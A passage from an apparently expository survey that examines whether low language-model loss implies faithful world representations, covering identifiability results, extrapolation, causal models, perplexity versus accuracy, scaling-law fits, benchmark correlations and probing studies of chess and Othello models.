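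Some differences, such as the octopus's inability to pick out a coconut, would not show up in any text. For these, s₁ is also zero, and no mixture of texts helps.

### Similar predictions, different representations

So far the question has been which distinctions a model keeps. Researchers who study a model's internal activations also want to know whether low loss determines how the model represents them. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, answer this for a class of models that includes most current language models. Such a model turns the context *x* into a list of *M* numbers, f(x), called its embedding. It also has a list g(y) of the same length for each token *y*, called the unembedding. The probability of a token is

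p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the dot product f(x)·g(y) is larger when the two lists point in similar directions, and the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Suppose two models of this kind, with embeddings f and f′ of equal length, give exactly the same probabilities in every context. Pick a reference token y₀. The logarithm of p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) is f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] in the first model, and the second must have the same value, so

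f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f′(x)·[g′(y) − g′(y₀)] for every token y.

If the first model has *M* tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent, they give *M* independent equations for the *M* numbers in f(x). The only solution is f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every context. The diversity condition requires this independence of the tokens and a matching independence of the contexts. Under that condition, two models with exactly equal predictions have embeddings that differ only by an invertible linear map. If a linear probe can read a board position from one model's embeddings, the same probe, adjusted for A, can read it from the other's.

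In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) study cases where the diversity condition fails or the two models have embeddings of different lengths. Equal predictions then fix only the part of each embedding that affects the predictions, and the rest can differ in ways that no linear map could undo. Even so, Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, some regularities hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. For example, under these conditions, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one such model, it is parallel in all of them.

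Those results require two models to make exactly the same predictions, which trained models never quite do. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence without any linear map relating their embeddings.

In two dimensions, the unembeddings in their construction are arrows of equal length from the centre of a circle, one for each token, and each context's embedding points most nearly towards the token that should come next. The second model is built by rearranging the tokens around the circle and moving each context's embedding along with its top token, keeping the angle between them. Both models then rank the same token first in every context, but the token ranked second may differ because the tokens have new neighbours. Lengthening the arrows gives the top token nearly all the probability in both models, so their predictions become nearly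 the same even though the embeddings have not moved. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a correlation that would be 1 for linearly related embeddings never rose above 0.001.

The construction relies on contexts where one token is almost certain. Nielsen and colleagues note that text often has only a few plausible continuations, but where several are plausible, the probabilities of the less likely tokens contribute to the KL divergence and constrain the embeddings more. The second model also keeps the same contexts apart, but differs in which ones lie close together. So the theorem weakens the inference from one model's representations to another's more than it weakens the case for fidelity to state.

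Nielsen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trained networks, using image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one training run the trucks ended up between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they disagreed substantially about individual pictures. They are therefore a poor example of models with different arrangements but nearly equal predictions.

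Nielsen and colleagues partly remedy this by defining another distance between models, which compares the log probabilities of unlikely tokens as well as likely ones. They prove that embeddings must be similar when this distance is small. But with 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the bound rules nothing out unless the distance is below 0.0005. In a simple classification task, wider networks were closer to each other on this measure and had more similar embeddings. This suggests larger models may converge in practice, though low loss alone would not force them to. These results concern only the final embedding, and nobody has comparable results for earlier layers, which researchers often probe.

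### Equal loss, different extrapolation

Models can also differ in what they do with unfamiliar input. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give an example with a language so simple that the lowest possible loss is known. Its sentences, such as aabb, are the strings of *a*s and *b*s that obey two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s match, and no *a* follows a *b*.

The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data. The KL divergence weights each prompt by how often it occurs, so this one has a weight of zero. A model can continue it in any way without changing its loss, even with unlimited training data. The model could still follow the first rule by adding bb, which makes three of each letter. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on the language and gave it prompts of this kind, eight letters long. Averaged over 20 training runs,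 it completed 43.7 percent of them with matching numbers of a's and b's, whereas an untrained network never did. They then trained two more models, each with an extra objective, designed to encourage matching in one and discourage it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of matching differed widely.

Since the loss didn't favour the matching rule, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7 percent to inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to adopt when it extrapolates. Their main reply to the problem they raise is that, although many models fit the data equally well, training doesn't pick among them at random and can favour rules that hold beyond the training data. It is less clear how far the remaining 56.3 percent should be called mistakes. The language has no sentence that begins abaa, so the data give no grounds for preferring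 the matching rule to some other description of the same sentences.

A second result covers prompts that are possible but very rare. Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Earlier researchers had proved that a perfect model of a certain artificial source has this ability if the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues show that a nearly perfect model may lack it. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, if the prompts are long enough, some model within that divergence of the source answers them wrongly. Such prompts are so improbable that the wrong answers hardly affect the average. Nobody expects training to produce such a model, but the reason is again inductive bias rather than the loss.

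### Predicting and intervening

Suppose a town's records show that a sluice gate was open on 10 percent of days, the river was high on 10 percent, and both happened on 9 percent. On days when the gate was open, the probability of high water was therefore 0.9. Opening the gate may release water that raises the river, or the keeper may open it to relieve a river that is already high. The lowest possible loss on the records is the same under both explanations. But if an engineer opens the gate on an arbitrary day to test it, the probability of high water is 0.9 under the first explanation and at most 0.1 under the second.

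An intervention is a change imposed from outside, like the engineer's, and a causal model also predicts the results of interventions. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that even knowing exactly how often things occur together is generally not enough to tell which causes which. They then prove a condition under which an agent must have a causal model. The agent decides based on what it observes, and its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. If it has zero regret under every intervention in a large set, one can reconstruct from its decisions the causal relations among all the variables that affect its results.

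The proof treats the agent as an oracle and looks for points at which its decision changes. Suppose the agent bets on whether the river will be high. An experimenter forces the river high with probability *p* and otherwise leaves it alone, and the agent knows this. If the river would naturally be high with probability 0.1, the agent should switch its bet from low to high when *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 passes one half, at *p* of about 0.44. The experimenter can calculate the natural probability from the value of *p* at which the agent switches, without observing the river. Similar tests with the gate forced open would show whether opening it raises the water.

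Richens and Everitt extend the result to imperfect agents, showing that for small regrets, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to keep regret low. These results link good performance to an accurate causal model, but they assume good performance under a wide range of known interventions. Low loss on held-out text from the same source does not meet that condition. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the decision does not change the environment, such as prediction, and it excludes finely tuned cases in which a cause never affects the expected result.

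A defender of the link between loss and modelling can reply that text also describes interventions and their results, as in experiments, repair manuals and accounts of what happened when someone tried something. If the town's records mentioned the engineer's tests and what the river did next, the two explanations would lead to different text, and a model that confused them would have excess loss. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively than in their theorems, that training across many domains gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model. It is an open question how much of the world's causal structure can be inferred from ordinary text in this way.

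### Confidence and accuracy

The last gap concerns using loss to choose between models. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study a task in which a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to reproduce it. Suppose a transformer correctly copies every prefix of some infinite string, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently long length, there is another string of that length that the model copies wrongly with a loss at most slightly above −log(1 − γ). With γ = 0.01, that is about 0.015 bits per token.

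Pasten and colleagues proved that if two long inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places, a transformer's predictions for them are nearly the same. The theorem applies to transformers whose position encoding meets a condition that most current ones satisfy. So if a model copies a long string correctly and we flip one bit of the string, the model still outputs the original, which is now wrong in one place. The loss at that place is large, but it is averaged over the whole string. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001 and is practically certain of 1,000 others, the loss of about 10 bits adds only 0.01 bits per token. The training signal from the error shrinks in the same way, so further training on such strings does little to correct it.

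Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of 0s and the same string ending in a 1. They used Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, and a small transformer they had trained to copy. As the strings grew longer, the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed while the losses on the two strings drew together. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. This is another example of the problem of rare distinctions, here within a single string.

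Averaging is not the only difficulty. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy *a* and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, 1 − γ. Its loss is

−a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ.

Veličković and colleagues use this formula to draw equal-perplexity curves. Each curve starts from one model and gives the accuracy that a more confident model would need for the same loss. Four imaginary models serve as examples.

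| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 1.03 bits |
| B | 70% | 90% | 1.10 bits |
| C | 90% | 60% | 0.80 bits |
| D | 77% | 80% | 0.78 bits |

The curve from A reaches 72 percent accuracy at 90 percent confidence. B lies just below the curve, so someone choosing by loss would pick A, even though A is no better than a coin toss. The curve from C slopes downwards at first because C is far less confident than its accuracy warrants. D has a lower loss than C despite making more than twice as many mistakes. Every curve reaches 100 percent accuracy at complete confidence, where a single mistake would make the loss infinite.

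These reversals depend on models whose confidence does not match their accuracy. If each model's confidence equalled its accuracy, loss would fall as accuracy rose, with A, B, D and C at 1.00, 0.88, 0.78 and 0.47 bits. B's probabilities are poor estimates, so its high loss correctly reflects its low fidelity to the text distribution. The loss is misleading only as a measure of which model had the right answer more often.

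Training on a source pushes a model's confidence to match its accuracy on that source, but nothing does this for unfamiliar input. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 bits, and saved a version every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, versions with lower loss tended to give better answers (a correlation of −0.94, where −1 would be a perfect match). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, meaning higher loss tended to go with better answers. The version that answered these longer strings best had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident.

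### What more data can do

More text of the same kind helps with rare distinctions, up to a point. Dalla Riva proves that enough examples will, with high probability, rule out every harmful merge, provided the learner gets close enough to the lowest loss on its sample. The number that suffices grows with the inverse square of the smallest increase in loss that any such merge causes. If that increase falls from 0.531 bits to 0.00005, the number grows about a hundred million times. This is a cautious upper limit, and real learners may need far fewer examples. The condition on loss is harder to escape, because training must still bring the loss to within 0.00005 bits of the best attainable. A larger sample does not increase the benefit of learning the distinction, which still matters in only one context in 10,000.

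No amount of text from the same source can distinguish states that the source never separates, determine how to continue a prompt it never contains, or decide between two causal explanations that fit it equally well. Text from new sources can help with all three. Adding medical texts about children would raise the loss of a model that ignored whether the drug was dangerous to them, and adding reports of tests on the gate would raise the loss of a model with the wrong causal explanation. But every finite body of text leaves some prompts that almost never occur in it, and the model's behaviour on those prompts depends on its inductive bias. Even a model trained on all text could not learn from it differences that no text could express.

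## Scaling studies: what improves as loss falls

Researchers estimate the entropy floor of ordinary text by training many models and extending the trend in their losses. They also give these models tests of knowledge, reading and arithmetic to see what else improves as loss falls.

### The constant in the scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with more than 16 billion. The amount of training text ranged from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

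L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other five numbers. Researchers call a formula like this a scaling law. The term with N represents the error that a network of limited size would make even after perfect training, and it shrinks as models grow. The term with D represents the error from training on limited text for a limited number of steps. E is the loss that remains when both terms reach zero. Hoffmann and colleagues expect it to correspond to the entropy of natural text, which would make it an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach.

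Their fit gave E as 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate it. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and got 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. The original team has since confirmed that the results differ mainly because its fitting program stopped before finding the best fit.

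The team's best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into both versions of the formula shows how much the disagreement affects the result.

| | Original fit | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated floor (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| The same floor as perplexity | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
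| Predicted excess loss | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The original fit and the refit give nearly the same value for Chinchilla's loss, which anyone with the model and the data could measure. Their estimates of its excess loss, which can't be measured, differ more. The original estimate is almost 50% higher than the refit's, a gap of about 0.1 bits per token, which is enough to hide about 1,900 of the rare distinctions in the earlier example.

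The standard error of 0.03 probably understates the uncertainty, since it assumes that the formula has the right shape and holds far beyond the largest model. Even if the shape is right, the data may not determine the formula's constants well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives an artificial example in which two versions of the formula both come within 1 percent of the best possible fit. Extended to 300 times the range of the data, they differ by a factor of 75 in the computing they predict a given loss will need. On four real datasets, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, versions that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread is because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. Still, E is the most extreme extrapolation, since it is the predicted loss of an infinitely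 large model with infinite data.

### A floor that depends on context

The floor also depends on how much earlier text the predictor can see. Shannon's experiments, in which people guessed the next letter of a text, suggested to him that the entropy of English levels off after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the experiment with four language models and contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. The loss per character was still falling slowly at the longest contexts on a large collection of web pages, but it seemed to level off on poems.

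A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy of text. Scheibner and colleagues consider it possible that, as an older conjecture holds, the entropy per character of some texts would fall to zero if the context grew without limit. The constant E is therefore at best the lowest possible loss for one mixture of text, one tokenizer and one maximum context length.

They also compared each model's loss with the average uncertainty in its own predictions. For three of the four models, the two agreed closely at long contexts. Models near the lowest achievable loss would show this agreement, but it is weak evidence that these models are near it, because worse predictors can show it too. A forecaster who ignores the clouds and announces a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, also has an average uncertainty equal to their average loss.

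Scheibner and colleagues had trained one of the four models, which has 1.7 billion parameters, so they could track what it learned over time. Its loss with short contexts nearly reached its final value early in training, while its loss with long contexts improved much more slowly. This gives some support to Branwen's argument, since tracking people and objects through a story is one way to use information from thousands of characters back. But a model can also use a longer context to identify a page's topic and style more exactly, or to learn which phrases the page keeps repeating, and breaking down loss by context length can't separate these from following a story.

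### Loss thresholds

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that lower loss brings broader ability. The researchers trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested versions saved during training. Another 28 models had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. The 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, covered trivia, reading comprehension, common sense, pronoun reference, exam questions and arithmetic.

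In the three main runs, scores on every benchmark rose as loss fell, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.99. Correlations this strong are easy to get from models in the middle of training, because nearly everything improves with training. A more informative result is that models of different sizes scored about the same when their losses were equal, even though the smaller models had more training. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models followed the same pattern on six tasks, except early in the largest model's training.

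Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start, but scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Other researchers had argued that marking answers only as right or wrong hides gradual progress and makes improvement look sudden. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the exam questions in two other ways, by the probability the models gave to the correct option and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over the four options. The threshold remained under both. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, which is the score a model gets by giving every option a probability of one quarter.

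If a model must have certain knowledge to reach a low enough loss, we would expect a threshold. But the evidence for one is thinner than the number of models suggests, because the 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks and only the three main runs show the climb. The value of 2.2 also applies only within this study, since losses on other text or with another tokenizer aren't comparable. Du and colleagues note that a model's answer to a question depends on its loss on that answer, which can differ a good deal from its average loss over a corpus. In their models, average loss indicated how far learning had progressed.

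A model can get worse at a particular skill while its loss falls. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests released versions of Pythia 160M, a small model, from different points in its training. The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the keys to", for example, the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John". Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every measurement, from 3.73 to 2.68, but its accuracy on the task dropped below chance before recovering. A model would do worse than chance if it had learned to repeat names from earlier in the text, which usually helps, before it had learned when not to. This result comes from one small model and one task, but it is enough to refute the claim that every reduction in loss makes a model more faithful in every respect.

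Loss and benchmark accuracy are also only loosely related among models with similar losses. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight small models on five benchmarks. All seven trained with the new methods scored above the baseline's average of 41 percent, but the most accurate one had only the third-lowest loss. The scores are so close that much of the ranking may be noise.

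Across a wider range of experiments, the relationship between loss and task performance is less orderly than Du and colleagues found. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend with pretraining loss in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. The 39 percent measures how often researchers can extend a straight line from small models to large ones. Loss may well be informative in some of the remaining cases, since a benchmark that stays at chance until a threshold and then improves steadily would not fit a linear trend even if loss predicted its score perfectly. In others, performance worsened as loss fell, as on tasks where larger models did worse.

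### From one loss to another

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the link between loss and ability "perplexity-capability correspondence" and traces it through a series of studies, including a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues. It adds that the models must have been trained on the same data for the correspondence to hold.

The condition comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who analysed more than 6,000 saved versions of models. For each one they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. When they plotted one against the other, models with the same training data and tokenizer fell on a single curve of the form

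L_y = K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two sets of text, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that such models could reach on them, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. A model moves down the curve as it trains.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, and changing the tokenizer moved it moderately. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens, had very little effect. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm had almost none.

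Two models with the same loss on educational web pages can have quite different losses on exam answers if one trained on such pages and the other on a broad mixture of code, books and web text. The loss on any one collection of text is therefore a poor measure of a model's general grasp of the world. The result for Mamba suggests that very different networks learn similar things from the same text. But the comparison used ordinary benchmarks, so it can't show whether the networks would also extrapolate alike to prompts that the training text doesn't cover, where inductive bias matters most.

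The curves also show that loss on correct answers can fall without any gain in accuracy. On two sets of science questions, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, the Mamba models' losses followed the curve as closely as on other benchmarks, but their accuracy never rose above chance. This can happen if a model is learning how answers to science questions are usually worded, which raises the probability of the wrong options as well as the correct ones.

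### How close benchmarks are to the training text

Training data may matter partly because some corpora resemble the benchmarks more than others. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested this with a deliberately crude measure that ignores word order. They counted how often each word occurs in a corpus and in a benchmark, then calculated the loss on the benchmark's words for a predictor that uses only the corpus frequencies. Each time "friction" occurs in the benchmark, the predictor's loss is 19.9 bits if the word makes up one in a million words of the corpus, and 16.6 bits if it makes up one in 100,000.

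Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on four corpora, using only three of the corpora for the largest size. For the largest models, this word-frequency loss predicted how the corpora ranked by accuracy on all eight benchmarks they plotted, even where the ranking went against the corpora's reputations. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that researchers regard as high in quality, did best on science questions but worse on everyday common sense than models trained on an older, more general collection.

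The corpora differ in many ways besides vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled test within one corpus. They ranked its documents by how closely their words matched seven chosen benchmarks, discarded the lowest-ranked 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, and trained models on equal amounts of what was left. Accuracy on the chosen benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of reduction in the word-frequency loss. Four other benchmarks showed no such trend.

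This weakens the inference from a better benchmark score to a better model of the world. The researchers raised scores on seven tests by changing the models' training documents, with no sign of a general improvement. The models may still have learned more than word frequencies, but word counts can't show whether they learned a subject or only its phrasing. Documents that use the vocabulary of school physics tend to be about school physics, so a model that trains on more of them also has more chances to learn how friction works.

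### Models with equal loss

Loss alone does not determine what a model has learned about the world. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models with equal loss can perform differently on tasks that depend on what they have learned. They used artificial text so that they could calculate the lowest achievable loss, which was 3.196 for sentences from a random grammar, 3.758 for the output of a hidden Markov model and 1.865 for text from an existing language model with a restricted vocabulary. Their networks predicted hidden tokens from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token, but the loss and its minimum work in the same way.

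Liu and colleagues found three ways to get models with practically the same loss, close to the minimum possible, that performed differently on later tasks. First, they kept training a network after its loss had stopped falling, and its accuracy on the later tasks kept rising. Second, they trained a larger network, which did better than a smaller one even though both had nearly reached the minimum loss. Third, they added a second training objective designed to make the network worse at the later tasks without changing its loss, and it did worse than a normally trained network with the same loss.

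For the two simplest sources, the later tasks were to identify hidden facts about how a sentence had arisen, such as which state the hidden Markov model had been in. The experiment therefore comes close to testing directly whether networks with equal loss represent the state equally faithfully. Liu and colleagues gave each network a new output layer for the later task and trained either that layer alone or the whole network. The differences remained when they trained only the new layer, which works like a linear probe. They also considered an imaginary network that represents its input as the list of correct probabilities for the hidden token. This network would have the lowest possible loss, but a linear probe did worse on those probabilities than on the trained networks' activations.

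These findings don't contradict the theory of perfect prediction, which allows networks to differ in how easily another layer can read the distinctions they keep, and in whether they hold other information that the predictions don't require. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training algorithm. They prove that the random noise in ordinary training favours flat solutions, meaning parameter settings where small changes barely raise the loss. In their experiments, the flatter networks did better on the later tasks.

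Du and colleagues reply that this theory applies only close to the floor, and large language models are still far from it. They add that Liu and colleagues tested networks after further training, whereas their own study used only prompting. These differences explain how model size could matter in one study and not in the other, but they don't show that equal loss guarantees equal ability in models far from the floor.

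*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that realistic language models with higher loss sometimes do better after further training. It compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. A model from the OLMo-2 family with about a billion parameters reached a loss of 2.609 with the usual setting. Two versions with stronger weight decay had higher losses, 2.621 and 2.706, but did noticeably better after further training on reasoning problems. Such reversals occurred in three of the five groups of models, although lower loss generally went with better results. The test measures how well a model learns from new training rather than what it already knew, so the models with higher loss need not have modelled the world better to begin with.

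### People as next-token predictors

People understand floods, recipes and lies better than the language models of 2019 did. If loss measured understanding, people should also have predicted text better than those models. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) used two online games to test whether they do.

In the first, 60 people guessed each token in passages from the web before the site revealed it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56 percent of the time on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice helped little, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent. Unfamiliar tokens explain some of the gap, which shrank considerably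 when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

Accuracy is coarser than loss, so the second game estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but we can calculate the probability a player gives the true token from how likely the other tokens seem relative to it. If a player thinks that two other tokens are each half as likely as the true one and that nothing else is possible, the relative likelihoods are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, so the player gives the true token a probability of 1/2. Shlegeris and colleagues showed players the true token beside one that a small model had proposed, asked how confident they were in each, and estimated the full sum from a sample of these comparisons.

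People again did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This result is less secure than the first because it rests on only 120 passages, players could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand. The scoring heavily penalizes badly judged confidence, so part of the difference reflects people's difficulty in giving probabilities rather than how well they understood the passage.

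Even so, the experiments show that understanding what a text is about is not enough for a low loss. A predictor also has to know how often writers choose each possible continuation, including rare names and set phrases, whereas a person needs only one reasonable continuation to write a sensible next sentence. A model can learn these frequencies from far more text than anyone could read. Loss therefore doesn't rank different kinds of predictor by understanding. The results of Du and colleagues are evidence for a weaker claim, that among similar models trained on the same text, the one with the lower loss usually understands more.

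### What benchmarks reveal about state and mechanism

Loss and benchmark scores correlate partly because of how researchers calculate the scores. On many multiple-choice tests, as Kim and colleagues explain, a program measures the model's loss on each option and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. The score therefore summarizes the same kind of probabilities as the loss does, but on different text.

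Benchmarks also vary in what a correct answer requires. In HellaSwag, where scores rose from the start, the model picks the most likely continuation of a description from several sentences, which is close to a test of fidelity to the text distribution. In WinoGrande, the model must work out who or what a pronoun refers to, which usually takes some record of the situation. GSM8K comes closest to testing mechanism, because a model that had only memorised answers would fail when the numbers in a problem changed. The gains that Du and colleagues found on GSM8K below the threshold are therefore better evidence of modelling than the gains on trivia, provided that the problems were new to the models.

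These benchmarks use ordinary questions, so however closely their scores follow the loss, they don't test whether a model treats two descriptions of one situation alike, or its fidelity to mechanism. To test the first, researchers would need matched questions, such as questions about two reports of the same flood that give the events in a different order, and would count a model as faithful only if its answers agreed. To test the second, they would have to change the rules or conditions and check whether the model's predictions changed correctly.

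The clearest measurements of loss and state in the same networks come from artificial sources. In experiments by Shai and colleagues, probes recovered belief states more accurately as loss approached the floor, while Liu and colleagues found that hidden facts could become easier to read after the loss had stopped falling. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) examines the uses of such representations in transformers that learn to solve a cube puzzle. Explicit training on how moves change the cube made its configuration easier to read with probes and the network easier to steer by altering that representation. Networks with more accurate probes then gained more from a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, in which a network tries solutions and learns from its successes. Because the explicit training added a new task, the experiment doesn't show how much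 of the improvement would have come from lower loss on the original sequences alone.

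## Probing studies: what models represent inside

A model can often give the right output without keeping any record of the situation, like the program that guesses columns in cumulative Connect-4. Researchers can look for such a record by training probes on a network's activations. The belief-state experiments did this for sources with only a few hidden states. Board games, the map of the world and a cube puzzle have far more states, but researchers can still check a probe's output against the true answer because they know it.

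### How researchers train and check a probe

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next character in transcripts of chess games, then probed them for the positions of the pieces. After each layer, the residual stream holds 512 numbers. For each square, the probe computes 13 weighted sums of these numbers and converts them into probabilities for the square's 13 possible states (empty, or holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour). Training adjusts only the probe's weights, to raise the probability of the square's actual state. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000.

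The best probe was right about 99.6 percent of squares, compared with 74.7 percent for a probe trained on a network with random parameters. The the second probe scored this high because many squares are empty and even a random network preserves some information about its input. The gap of 25 percentage points, rather than the 99.6 percent alone, is the evidence that training produced a record of the board.

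A probe can also learn to compute something the network doesn't represent. The moves of a game determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a network that stored only the moves. To test for this, researchers use a control task, in which they keep the network and the probe but replace the true labels with arbitrary ones, for example by assigning each word a random category. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well, its success with the true ones is little evidence about the network. Shai and colleagues' shuffled belief states served a similar purpose. Many researchers also prefer linear probes because a weighted sum of activations can't work out the board from the moves.

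Even a probe that passes these checks can't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers edit the activations and see how the output changes, as Ehrlich and colleagues did with beliefs. For example, if they edit the activations so that the probe no longer finds a bishop on a certain square, a network that uses this information should stop predicting moves for that bishop. Such a result is stronger evidence of use than an accurate probe, though the edit can also disturb other information or create activations that no real input would produce.

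### Othello as a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares where the players placed discs, not the discs' colours. Because a disc can change colour many times, a reader has to replay the game to work out who owns a square.

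In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello games. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 games between expert players. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the second and 93 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers also trained a network on random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02 percent.

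Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty had an error rate of at least 20 percent, even on the network trained on random games. Probes with one extra layer, which can compute more than weighted sums, had a lowest error of 1.7 percent on that network and 9.4 percent on the network trained on expert games. On an untrained network, their error was at least 25 percent.

Probes also recovered the board more accurately from the network that made fewer illegal moves. But Li and colleagues compared the networks by training set, not by loss, and the two sets differed in size and style of play. Researchers could calculate the entropy floor for the random games from the number of legal moves at each turn, but how often a network's top choice was illegal doesn't show how close its loss came to that floor.

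Li and colleagues next edited the network's internal representation of the board. They picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe assigned it a different colour, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer so that the network could not restore the original from information left elsewhere. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. Scored against the altered board, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

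Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game could reach, and these averaged only 0.06 errors. This is some evidence of fidelity to mechanism, since no transcript could have shown the network which moves are legal on those boards. The test is limited, though, because each altered board differs from a real one in a single square.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they used the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Their best linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, while a linear probe using the old labels got 75 percent. Always guessing the most common content of each square at that point in the game, without using the network, gets 61.8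 percent.

Changing the labels from disc colour to "mine" or "the opponent's" matters because the players alternate. A pattern of activations that means "mine" stands for a black disc when Black is to move and a white disc one move later. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its weights after every move, but its weights are fixed. The relative labels also suit the rules of Othello, which are the same for both players. So when a probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form that the researchers haven't thought of.

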